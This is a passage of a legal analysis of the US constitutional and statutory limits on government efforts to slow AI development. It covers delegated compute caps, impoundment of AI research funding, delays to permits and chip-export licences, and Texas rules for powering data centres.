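Congress may let private bodies advise the government but not make the decisions themselves. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, it upheld a new law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them.

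The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are permissible under this rule because they cannot restrict a model themselves. Congress could not let the largest laboratories vote on a training ceiling that bound their smaller rivals, but it could let them propose one to Commerce. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court allowed the FCC to use figures from a private company, even though the agency rarely changed them, because they had no effect until the agency approved them.

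### Why Congress cannot keep a veto

Neither chamber of Congress may keep a veto like the one the EU's Parliament and Council each have over delegated acts. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned an immigration law that let either chamber overturn the Attorney General's decision to let a deportable person stay. The House overturned such a decision for Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president.

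If the Secretary of Commerce ordered a six-month compute cap, the Senate therefore could not cancel it by its own vote. Both chambers could pass a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, and would probably want to if the Secretary was carrying out the president's policy. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. The three justices in *Learning Resources* who relied on the major questions doctrine raised the same difficulty about ending a national emergency.

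Congress has more control if it sets an expiry date for the cap and requires a new statute to extend it. Either chamber can then end the cap by doing nothing. Congress can also require an official to report a proposed cap and wait a set number of days before it takes effect, though a waiting period does little against a danger that is already unfolding.

### Hearings and idle chips

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take away property without due process of law. If an order rests on facts about one company, that company must normally get notice and a chance to answer. In an emergency, officials may act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. In 1908, for instance, the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food that inspectors considered rotten without first giving its owner a hearing.

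A company could reasonably argue that the FRONTIER Act's wait of up to 40 days between an order and a decision is too long for a business that loses customers every day. A general rule for all developers does not require individual hearings, but there are so few frontier developers that such a rule may in effect be an order against three or four companies.

The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes property for public use. An order to stop using chips would usually not count as a taking. In 1942 the War Production Board closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war effort. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Court held that the government owed them nothing, because it had not occupied or used the mines.

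A laboratory could answer that unmined gold keeps its value, while chips quickly become outdated. Courts consider the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action, so a cap lasting several years would be riskier than one lasting three months.

### Two clauses put to the test

A drafter in a hurry might write this:

> The President may regulate the use of computing power for artificial intelligence as the public interest requires.

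The Court has accepted "public interest" as a standard for broadcasting licences, but only because the rest of the broadcasting law gave the phrase a meaning. This clause has no such context and, like the oil law of 1935, does not specify when or why the president should act, so a company could reasonably ask a court to strike it down.

A court might read the clause narrowly rather than strike it down, since judges try to interpret statutes in ways that keep them constitutional. It could hold that "regulate" allows reporting duties and safety rules but not a cap on the whole industry. The president would then have much less power than the drafter intended, and might discover this only during an emergency.

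A more careful drafter might write this instead:

> The Secretary of Commerce may limit the computing power that developers use to train AI models above 10^26 operations. The Secretary must first find, in writing and on stated evidence, that such training presents a material risk of more than 50 deaths in a single incident. The limit must be just strict enough to prevent that harm. It expires after 90 days unless Congress extends it by law. Each developer may have a hearing within 10 days and then appeal to a federal court.

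This clause states the power explicitly, so the government would not have to infer it from a general word. The required finding determines when the Secretary acts, and "sufficient" and "no stricter" limit how far the Secretary may go, as "sufficient" limited the agency in *Consumers' Research*. The president can dismiss the Secretary, and neither chamber of Congress has a veto. Developers get a prompt hearing, and 90 days is short enough to make a claim for compensation difficult.

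Gorsuch could still object that the Secretary chooses how low to set the limit. Congress could fix this by writing the limit into the statute. A developer whose model was harmless could also argue that a limit on everyone was stricter than necessary. The Secretary would then have to show that the danger came from training such models in general, or exempt that developer.

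## When does holding back public money for AI become unlawful?

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 is the main law on when a president may slow federal spending, including spending on AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates the executive branch for Congress, defines an impoundment in its publication *Impoundment Control Act* as any action or inaction by which the executive branch delays or withholds funding that Congress has enacted.

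The Impoundment Control Act applies to money that Congress provides, such as funding for research grants, public supercomputers and programmes run by the states. If Google postpones a data centre, or the government orders OpenAI to halve a training run, that is not an impoundment, because Congress did not provide the money. Repealing the act would therefore give the president no new power over private laboratories.

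### From appropriation to payment

Suppose Congress appropriates $400 million to the National Science Foundation (NSF) to buy an AI computer for university researchers. The money is available for one fiscal year, from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027.

Before the NSF can spend the money, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, must apportion it, which means releasing it in parts by date or by project. For example, OMB might release $20 million in the autumn to prepare the site and $380 million in the spring for the machine. Apportionment exists mainly to keep agencies from running out of money before the year ends. It is binding, so an NSF official who commits more than OMB has released breaks the law.

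The NSF then obligates the money by making a legal commitment, such as signing a contract or awarding a grant. The money expires if the NSF has not done this by 30 September 2027. If it signs a contract for the computer by then, it generally has five more years after that date to pay the bills.

A president who wants to slow the project could have OMB delay the apportionment, have the NSF put off the contract, or stop payments after the NSF has signed. In 2019 OMB held back about $214 million of military aid for Ukraine by using apportionment footnotes that barred the Pentagon from obligating the money. GAO later found that OMB had broken the Impoundment Control Act by withholding the aid for policy reasons.

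### Deferrals and rescissions

The act calls a temporary delay a deferral. The term covers withholding or delaying the obligation or payment of funds, and any other executive "action or inaction" that effectively prevents either. The act therefore applies even when officials delay a project without issuing an order.

To defer money, the president must send Congress a special message with the amount and the reasons. The deferral may not run past the end of the fiscal year. According to the U.S. Code (2024), deferrals are permissible only:

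- to provide for contingencies;
- to achieve savings that come from changed requirements or more efficient operations;
- as specifically provided by law.

The Impoundment Control Act lets officials defer money only for the purposes it lists, such as providing for contingencies. A contingency might be a greater need for the money later in the year, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *What Is a Legal Deferral Under the Impoundment Control Act?* The act does not let a president delay spending to reconsider priorities, advance an agenda or conduct an open-ended review.

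Before 1974, the law also let presidents set money aside when "other developments" since the appropriation made savings possible. A president might have argued that an alarming advance in AI was such a development, but Congress removed those words when it passed the Impoundment Control Act.

A president who wants to cancel money must propose a rescission to Congress, and may do so for policy reasons. The president can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal, not counting any recess of more than three days by either chamber. If Congress does not pass a bill approving the cut in that time, the agency must make the money available, and the president cannot propose cancelling it again.

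The president cannot use this procedure to withhold money that a law requires the government to spend, because a provision known as the fourth disclaimer prevents the act from overriding such laws. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO* describes how GAO applied this provision to Head Start, a federal preschool programme. From mid-January to mid-April 2025, Head Start payments were roughly 65 per cent of the previous year's level, although its statute requires payment in most circumstances. If Congress ordered the NSF to award the full $400 million, the president probably could not hold it back even for the 45 days.

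The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, reviews each special message and tells Congress about any impoundment the president has failed to report or has mislabelled. If an agency still does not release the money, the Comptroller General may sue in federal court in Washington. A Comptroller General has sued only once, in 1975, and the Ford administration released the housing money before the court ruled.

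### How the courts shaped the rules

In 1972 Congress overrode President Nixon's veto of a water-pollution law that provided $11 billion over two years for city sewers and treatment plants. Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to allot only $5 billion of it. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the law gave the agency no discretion to allot less than the full amount. The government had relied on the phrase "not to exceed" in the law, but the Court did not believe that Congress had meant to let the president shrink such an ambitious programme.

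*Train* interpreted one statute and did not decide whether the Constitution lets presidents impound funds, but lower courts did address that question. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), counts more than 60 suits over Nixon's impoundments and says that courts consistently rejected his claim of constitutional power. The cases then depended on whether a particular law required the spending, and a dispute over the NSF's computer would start with the same question.

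The 1974 act originally let presidents defer money for policy reasons unless either chamber of Congress voted to stop them. After *Chadha* ended this kind of one-chamber veto in 1983, President Reagan kept deferring money, including funds for housing and urban development. New Haven and other cities sued. In *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987), the D.C. Circuit struck down the entire deferral power along with the veto, because Congress would not have granted the power without the veto. Congress then amended the act to include the present three grounds for deferral. Budget Counsel's *Codification of Law Regarding Deferral Authority* reproduces the amendment.

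*New Haven* illustrates a risk in drafting a compute statute. If Congress gives an official a broad power and relies on an unconstitutional check to limit it, a court may strike down both, and the government could lose the power just when it tries to use it.

In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Line Item Veto Act was unconstitutional. The act let the president sign a law and then cancel individual items in it, which the Court said changed the text of the law without a new vote in Congress. President Clinton had used the act to cancel several items, including a provision that would have let New York keep up to $2.6 billion in disputed Medicaid money.

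The Court distinguished this from the spending discretion Congress has often given presidents. Congress can therefore appropriate "up to $400 million" for an AI computer and leave the final sum to the president's judgement, but it cannot let the president strike a $400 million appropriation from the law.

### Delays that are not impoundments

Agencies often spend late without breaking the act. GAO calls it a programmatic delay when officials are taking the steps needed to run a programme but something such as a late bid or a required environmental review slows them down. The president does not have to send a special message about such a delay.

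The difference can be hard to see when a president also dislikes the programme. On taking office in 2021, President Biden paused construction of the border wall, which he had campaigned against. GAO found no violation, because officials showed that they needed time to review environmental effects, consult landowners and others, and make new estimates of what the projects required. A political motive therefore does not make a delay unlawful if officials can point to real work that explains it.

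The agency and the executive branch must justify withholding the money. In 2025 the Institute of Museum and Library Services suspended grants and cut staff after a presidential order, and did not reply to GAO's questions. GAO relied on public evidence and found a violation.

In its decisions on research money, GAO has found some explanations for withholding funds inadequate. Its *Department of Health and Human Services—National Institutes of Health* (2025) concerns the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. NIH cancelled existing grants under several executive orders, and its parent department stopped publishing notices of grant-review meetings, a key step towards new awards.

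According to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump administration illegally axed NIH grants, government watchdog says*, GAO estimated that between February and June 2025 NIH awarded about $8 billion less than a year earlier and cut more than 1,800 active grants. NIH's parent department replied that the pause in review meetings had been short and that it had since scheduled or held 837 of them, 186 more than in the same period of 2024. GAO found that this did not explain why the department had stopped the meetings. An official could slow AI research in the same way, without mentioning money, by keeping the panels that judge proposals from meeting.

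GAO issued two more such decisions on 7 October 2026. Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds* reports that one found that $78 million had been unlawfully withheld at the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which had lost all the staff who managed its outside grants. But GAO does not treat every staff cut as an impoundment. In 2025 it cleared the Department of Homeland Security over job cuts in three oversight offices.

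The other October decision, GAO's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency—Application of Impoundment Control Act*, concerned more than $1.5 billion in community grants that the EPA had already awarded. The EPA decided to end the programme, stopped payments and later terminated the grants, all without a special message. GAO found that both withholding the payments and terminating the awards violated the act. The act may therefore still apply after an agency has signed a contract for an AI computer.

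### Moving money instead of holding it

A president can also cut a programme's funding by spending its money on something else. For 2025 Congress provided $137 million for wind-energy research and $318 million for solar. The Energy Department planned to spend $29.8 million on wind and $41.9 million on solar, and to give more to sources such as geothermal. In June 2026 GAO concluded that the department had to follow Congress's amounts, according to *GAO Investigation Requested by Murray, Kaptur Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding*, an EIN Presswire press release from the two Democrats who requested the decision. That finding rested on other spending laws, which require agencies to use money only for the purposes and up to the amounts that Congress has set.

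A similar allegation involves AI more directly, but here the money may have been moved to AI instead of withheld from it. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked about reports that the White House was diverting nearly $1 billion from the NSF to a $1.5 billion project of its own. She asked whether the money was going to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, denied that the White House chooses which NSF proposals get funding and said he did not know the details of the agency's money. If the reports are right and the money did go to Genesis, funding for other sciences has been diverted to AI.

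### Pocket rescissions

In a pocket rescission, the president proposes cancelling money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before the 45 days are up. On 28 August 2025 President Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire on 30 September. According to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, no president had done this for nearly 50 years.

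Aid organisations had already sued, and a federal judge ordered the government to obligate the money. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended that order for the $4 billion still in dispute. The majority thought the government had sufficiently shown that the Impoundment Control Act bars private groups from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual statute for challenging agencies, and that harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh harm to the groups. The Court called this a preliminary view and did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful, but the money expired four days later.

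Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, objected that the act disclaims any effect on the claims of "any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". The government read this as covering only lawsuits already under way in 1974. Kagan pointed out that the text contains no such limit, and that a month earlier the government had told an appeals court that private groups could sue to enforce spending laws. Her reading fits the words better, and the majority did not answer it in its short order.

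Trump tried again on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and with the House away until after the elections. This time he proposed cancelling $810 million across 11 accounts, all of it domestic spending. The largest part, about $567 million, was for refugee assistance, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Topline* (2026). Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback* describes smaller cuts to education and research, including $500,000 for a University of California study of healthcare for transgender patients.

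Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports that the White House argues the Impoundment Control Act allows pocket rescissions because it does not expressly forbid them. The act permits 45 days of withholding and does not expressly require those days to end before the money expires. However, GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) states that agencies must make the money available unless Congress completes a bill to cancel it.

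GAO has the stronger argument, because under the act a proposed cut takes effect only if Congress approves it. A pocket rescission takes effect without that approval, so a president could cancel almost any one-year appropriation by waiting until late August to propose the cut. But no court has settled the question, and the foreign-policy reasoning in the 2025 order would help the government less in a dispute over domestic spending.

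Representative Brendan Boyle has proposed a bill that would require OMB to release funds at least 90 days before they expire. Senators Patty Murray and Jeff Merkley tried to pass a ban on rescission requests during those 90 days, but a Republican senator blocked it.

### Who can enforce the act?

If private groups cannot sue, enforcement depends largely on the Comptroller General. International Business Times UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026) cites a count of 12 GAO findings that the administration violated the act. GAO's findings do not bind the executive branch, and OMB director Russell Vought has dismissed GAO as "hyper partisan".

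Trump has nominated one of Vought's deputies, Eric Ueland, to a 15-year term as Comptroller General. A Senate committee approved him 8 to 7 on 1 December 2026. Ueland said he had avoided reading GAO's impoundment reports so as not to prejudge them, and promised to resist interference. If the Senate confirms him and the Court's preliminary view becomes final, a former White House budget official would decide whether to sue over the White House's impoundments.

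People who have already won grants have other ways to sue. In early 2025 OMB ordered a broad pause on federal grants and loans. Law & Crime's *Appeals court signs off on blocking Trump's 'categorical' spending freeze* reports that in March 2026 the First Circuit largely upheld orders against the freeze, because the government had not shown that the freeze rested on reasoned assessments. However, the court removed an instruction to pay specific sums to the states. OMB had withdrawn its memo, but the First Circuit accepted a finding that the withdrawal was "in name only". Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze* reports that in a separate case in August, the D.C. Circuit held that the same withdrawal had left nothing to decide.

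OMB's rules let agencies end some grants that no longer serve their priorities. But Larson reports in *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants* that Judge Indira Talwani ruled in July 2026 that agencies cannot apply new priorities to grants they have already awarded. They may set priorities for future grants if they tell applicants beforehand. An agency that wants the option of pausing large AI experiments would therefore be wise to include that condition in the grant from the start.

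In August 2026, six of ten judges on the full D.C. Circuit held that the EPA had probably broken the law by terminating grants from a $20 billion clean-energy fund over a policy disagreement, as the Los Angeles Times' *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong* (2026) reports. The government argued that this was a contract dispute for another court, which can award money but cannot keep a grant going. American Greatness' *$20 Billion In Suspicious Biden-Era Climate Grants Remains Frozen* (2026) reports that the court kept the money frozen until 9 November so that the government could prepare an appeal. Even researchers who win a suit may not get their money in time to keep a laboratory open.

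The reason for a funding cut can also make it unlawful. In November 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that requires the NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities to keep paying $59 million in grants, according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End 'DEI' Grants*. The appeals court had found that the agencies probably violated researchers' right to free speech by punishing them for their viewpoints. The NSF would face the same problem if it cancelled grants because the researchers had called AI dangerous, or harmless. A limit on the size of training runs would be legally safer because it applies whatever the researcher believes.

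### Four reasons to delay a $400 million computer

In the example of the hypothetical NSF computer, whether a delay is lawful depends heavily on the reason for it. The table separates rescission proposals by when the president sends them.

| Why the money is waiting | Is the delay lawful? |
|---|---|
| The supplier is late | Yes, while the NSF keeps working towards a contract |
| Officials think AI is moving too fast | No |
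| The president proposed a rescission in March | Yes, for 45 days of congressional session |
| The president proposed a rescission in late August | GAO says not past 30 September; the White House disagrees |
| The statute requires a safety finding first | Yes, until the official makes the finding |

If the chip supplier needs until May to submit a firm price, the NSF can wait, because this is a programmatic delay. A late delivery matters less than a late bid, because the NSF only has to sign the contract by 30 September 2027 and can accept the machine in 2028. But if another supplier were ready and officials kept waiting without a good reason, GAO could conclude that they were using the late supplier as an excuse to hold back the money.

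Suppose instead that the NSF's director delays the contract because more public compute would speed up a dangerous technology. This is a policy deferral, and a special message to Congress would not make it lawful. A possible AI disaster is not a "contingency", which in budget law means a need for the money that may arise later. An attack as serious as the one on Hugging Face would strengthen the case for a new law, but it would not expand the three grounds for deferral in the existing one.

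Some related delays would be lawful. If a new chip due in June would deliver the same performance for $350 million, the president could defer the purchase to save $50 million, provided the NSF could still sign in time. A two-month security review needed to write the contract would probably count as a programmatic delay, but an open-ended review of whether the government should build AI computers would not.

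The president could propose a rescission, openly telling Congress that AI is moving too fast and asking it to cancel the $400 million. If the message went out on 1 March and Congress took a two-week recess, the withholding could last until about 29 April. Congress could cancel all or part of the money. If it did not, the NSF would have five months left to sign a contract.

If the president sent the same message on 28 August, the money would expire on 30 September, before the 45 days ended on 12 October at the earliest. A university that had hoped to use the computer would have trouble suing under the Supreme Court's preliminary view, and it would have no grant or contract of its own to enforce.

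Congress could instead bar the NSF from obligating the money until its director finds, in writing, that the operators can detect and stop an unauthorised training run. The director would have to wait until then, because the law specifically provides for the delay. *Clinton* would not prevent this, since the director would be following the text of the appropriation.

Under this clause, a director who opposed the computer could block it by never making a decision. A court can order an official to decide, as it can with a neglected permit application, but the money might expire first. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the finding, requiring reasons for a refusal, and making the money available for three years instead of one.

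Congress could use similar wording to authorize officials to slow public AI spending. For example, it could let the director suspend work on the computer for up to 90 days after finding that an AI system had escaped its operators' control.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has slowed a field of research before by holding back grants. On 17 October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird-flu samples, the Obama administration announced that it would stop new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Such experiments give a virus new abilities, sometimes making it deadlier or more contagious, so that researchers can learn how dangerous strains might arise. The administration also asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily, whoever was funding it.

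The pause affected about 20 NIH projects. NIH later let roughly half continue, partly because some were useful for developing vaccines and treatments. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a special review for experiments that might create a pandemic virus.

NIH could pause funding for one kind of experiment and spend the same money on others, because Congress gives it large sums for broad fields such as infectious disease and mostly lets the agency choose the projects. In 2025, by contrast, GAO found that NIH's total awards had fallen by billions of dollars.

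The NSF could slow part of AI research the same way, by declining new grants for training models above a certain size and spending its full AI budget on other projects, such as safety research. It could not do this with the $400 million, which Congress provided for one specific machine.

The pause is a weak precedent for limiting frontier AI, because privately funded virologists could legally continue their experiments and frontier laboratories do not depend on federal grants. It does show that a temporary pause can last for years. This one was meant to allow time to assess the risks and write a policy, and it took more than three years to end.

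### Broadband money and state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that used federal money to discourage states from regulating AI. Under the order, the Commerce Department was to identify state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws would lose access to part of their broadband funding "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The money comes from a $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The order targets the roughly $20 billion that remains after states have paid to build networks. Congress let states use leftover money for related purposes, such as helping people get online.

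States have a strong argument that Commerce cannot add this condition. Congress divided most of the money according to how many homes and businesses lacked good service, and did not mention AI laws. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on federal grants to states must be clear in the statute and related to the purpose of the programme. The government can reply that the 2021 law gives Commerce some control over the leftover money. It can also cite the order's claim that conflicting state AI laws could undermine the new networks, but that link seems weak because a state's rules on testing AI models have little to do with whether a rural home gets a fibre connection.

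Commerce would arguably also violate the Impoundment Control Act if it held a state's money until the state repealed its AI law, because it would be delaying the spending for a policy reason. In May 2025 GAO found that the Transportation Department had violated the act by pausing money for electric-vehicle chargers, which Congress had also promised to states by formula in the 2021 law. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Recent GAO Decisions Demonstrate the Limits of Impoundment* notes that GAO's later decision on museums and libraries followed largely the same reasoning.

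The broadband money does not expire at the end of the fiscal year, so the president could not cancel it with a pocket rescission. A state that won in court after two years could still receive its share. The same rules would bind a later president who withheld broadband money from states because they had not passed stricter AI regulation.

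## When is delaying a licence, permit or grid connection unlawful?

A government can slow private computing by leaving an application unanswered. A chip exporter may need a licence from the Commerce Department, and a data centre may need a wetlands permit or a connection to the electricity grid. The main law on such delays by federal agencies is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires an agency to conclude a matter presented to it "within a reasonable time" and lets a court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Impoundment Control Act does not cover these delays, because they do not withhold public money.

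### The duty to decide

The U.S. Supreme Court limited that remedy in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Conservation groups had sued the Bureau of Land Management because off-road vehicles were damaging land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The law required the Bureau to keep the land suitable for that protection but let it choose how. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a judge can order an agency to take an action only if the action is discrete, such as issuing a rule or deciding on a licence, and required by law.

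Under this test, a campaign group could not sue a department for failing to "keep AI safe". It would have a much better case if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act and the Secretary of Homeland Security missed the 90-day deadline for updating the Act's definitions. A judge could then order the Secretary to issue the update, but could not choose the new compute threshold.

Likewise, a developer waiting for a permit can win an order requiring a decision, but the decision may be a refusal. If the law lets an official grant a request but does not require a decision on it, the developer cannot win such an order. The Court said that a delay "cannot be unreasonable with respect to action that is not required".

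### How long is too long?

Judges usually measure delay by six factors from the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984). The Federal Communications Commission had spent almost five years on one question about whether AT&T had overcharged its customers, and nearly two years on another. Drawing on its earlier cases, the court set out these considerations:

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
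- A timetable in the statute, or another sign of the speed Congress expected, can show what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
- Speeding up one decision may hold up work of higher or competing priority.
- The court should consider who is harmed by the delay, and how badly.
- A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency has done nothing improper.

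The factors have no fixed weights and set no maximum delay. In an earlier case, the same court found that four years was too long for a decision on telephone rates and said that such decisions should take months or "occasionally a year or two". Even in 1984, the court told the commission to name its own target dates within 30 days and then report on its progress every 60 days, rather than ordering it to decide by a certain day.

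Applicants who have plainly waited too long often lose on the fourth factor. In a case over the Mashpee Wampanoag's petition for federal recognition as a tribe, the D.C. Circuit (2003) described a queue of ten petitions, six of which had waited at least five years. Congress's auditors thought that clearing the backlog could take 15 years. A trial judge ordered the government to start on the Mashpee petition at once, but the appeals court set the order aside because the judge had not properly considered the other petitioners and the agency's limited staff. A data-centre developer in a long queue would face the same objection.

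Gavoor and Platt (2025, *Administrative Law Review*) call the six factors "malleable and increasingly ineffective". They propose that courts look more closely at how an agency operates and at the deadlines Congress has set. Some of those deadlines already affect AI projects. For example, the Clean Air Act requires a decision on a permit for a major source of pollution within a year of a complete application, and a developer that builds a large gas-fired power plant for its data centre may need such a permit.

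### The halt on wind permits

Courts distinguish between an agency that decides slowly and one that has stopped deciding at all. On 20 January 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to issue no new permits, leases or loans for wind projects until they had completed a broad review of wind leasing and permitting. The Interior Department's order carrying this out was supposed to last 60 days, but the halt continued after that. Seventeen states, the District of Columbia and a clean-energy trade group sued several of the agencies.

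In *New York v. Trump*, Judge Patti Saris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts struck down the halt on 8 December 2025. The government had argued that a temporary pause was not a final decision, so a court could not review it. Saris answered that the agencies had made a final decision about what would happen until the government's review ended. The halt had already lasted more than ten months, and the agencies could not say when the review would end.

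Saris found the halt unlawful because the agencies had not explained it and conceded that they had considered only the president's instruction. She also found that it broke their duty to decide applications within a reasonable time. A new administration may review how it grants permits, she wrote, but agencies may not refuse to decide applications for an unspecified period during the review.

The government also argued that the states had used the wrong part of the Administrative Procedure Act and could sue only to compel particular decisions. Saris disagreed and let them challenge the policy itself. This made their case much easier, because they did not have to show that each application had waited too long under the six factors. Judges had earlier ruled similarly against a Biden administration pause on oil and gas leases and an Obama administration halt to deepwater drilling permits.

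The ruling did not itself grant any permits. Saris expressed no view on whether any project deserved a permit, and the National Law Review's *Federal Judge Vacates Trump Administration's Halt to Wind Energy Permitting* (2025) notes that she gave no relief to specific projects. An agency could obey her ruling and still take many months to decide each application.

The government filed notice of appeal on 17 February 2026, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *NY et al. v. Trump* (2026). It later dropped the appeal, and the First Circuit dismissed it on 15 June, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Secures Final Victory As Court Dismisses Trump Administration's Appeal* (2026). E&E News' *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight* reports that the Interior Department gave the court no explanation. The judgment is final, but no appeals court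 has endorsed its reasoning, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree.

In November 2025 the Supreme Court let the State Department enforce a new passport policy without giving its own reasons, because a statute tells the department to follow the president's rules on passports. Saris held that that decision did not help the wind agencies, since no statute told them to follow the president's rules on wind permits. If Congress gave a power over compute to the president personally, the agency carrying it out might therefore not have to justify a halt. Both House bills of July 2026 give the power to a cabinet secretary instead.

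### Backlogs in chip-export licences

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to decide an export licence application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to official figures cited in an industry report, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). BIS also processed nearly 20 per cent fewer applications. These figures cover all controlled goods, from machine tools to chemicals, so they do not show how long licences for AI chips take.

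Some waits are also much longer than the average. In the council's survey of companies, 66 per cent had licences pending for at least three months and 31 per cent had some pending for one to two years. The respondents have an interest in faster approvals, but other accounts also describe a slowdown. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) attributes the slowdown to staff departures and a lack of policy direction, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) cites a long government shutdown as another cause.

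For exporters in general, the wait can matter more than the risk of refusal. Marine Link reports that BIS denied only 2 per cent of 37,943 applications in the 2023 fiscal year. Advanced chips for China were an exception. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS presumed it would refuse those applications. Under the looser policy of January 2026, a seller that once expected a refusal may instead wait months for an answer.

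If the ordinary law of delay applied, a wait of 62 days would almost certainly be lawful. An exporter who waited two years would have a plausible case, although the government would point to national security and the other applicants in the queue. Refusing to decide any chip licences until an open-ended review was over would be much like the wind halt.

But the ordinary law does not apply to export licences, because the U.S. Code exempts export controls from both the duty to decide within a reasonable time and a court's power to compel a decision. The export statute has its own, weaker standard. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce must ensure that officials decide on licences "in an expeditious manner", but the only time limit is a non-binding "sense of Congress" that decisions should generally take 30 days.

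The 90-day limit that the council describes as statutory comes from Commerce's regulations, not from a statute. Officials can also take longer than 90 days, because the BIS rules do not count the time they spend on certain checks before granting a licence.

An exporter could still ask for mandamus, a much older court order that makes an official perform a clear legal duty. Gavoor and Platt argue that courts have wrongly merged mandamus with claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which suggests that mandamus could remain available where Congress has excluded that act. But mandamus traditionally enforces only specific commands, and the word "expeditious" is too vague to be one.

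Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, have proposed a firmer rule. Their bill would direct BIS to decide within 90 days and have the Comptroller General audit its licensing, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. A fixed statutory deadline would make a mandamus claim much stronger.

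A backlog of this kind slows the growth of computing abroad but does not slow American laboratories. It might even help them if suppliers sold the delayed chips in the United States instead.

### What Texas may do to large electricity users

In Texas, the delay concerns electricity for new data centres. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state, and the Public Utility Commission supervises ERCOT. On 20 June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6, which gave both bodies new powers over very large customers.

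The law requires the commission to set standards for connecting customers whose demand at one site exceeds 75 megawatts. The commission can lower that threshold. Ignoring the power used for cooling, 75 megawatts would run about 60,000 Nvidia H100s, which could reach the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold in about 19 days at full speed. The standards therefore cover almost any new site in the ERCOT region built to train frontier models, along with many large factories.

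Senate Bill 6 also lets the grid operator, ERCOT, reduce a customer's power in an emergency. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) says large users have duties to disclose information and curtail their demand. Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* describes a separate programme in which ERCOT must give at least 24 hours' notice and the customer's reduction lasts for the whole emergency.

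This does limit computing, since a data centre with less power must run fewer chips unless it has its own generators. But the trigger is a shortage of electricity, and the law gives ERCOT no reason to consider what the chips are doing. The Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill lists the aims of the connection standards as supporting business development, keeping the grid reliable, and limiting the risk of paying for power lines that nobody uses. An official who refused a connection because AI was advancing too quickly would be acting outside those aims.

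The law directly addresses official inaction in one situation, where a data centre wants to draw power from an existing plant beside it. If the commission does not act on the study of how the arrangement would affect the grid, the arrangement goes ahead by default. The commission can impose conditions, such as a duty to reduce demand, and must review any condition without an end date at least every five years.

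### Governor Abbott's pause

On 3 August 2026 Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre in ERCOT's connection process before any of those projects went forward. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) adds that the state would deny a connection to any project that did not comply with the two bodies' requirements. The order applied to these projects regardless of what their computers were used for. It did not disconnect data centres already in operation or cover parts of Texas on other grids, such as El Paso.

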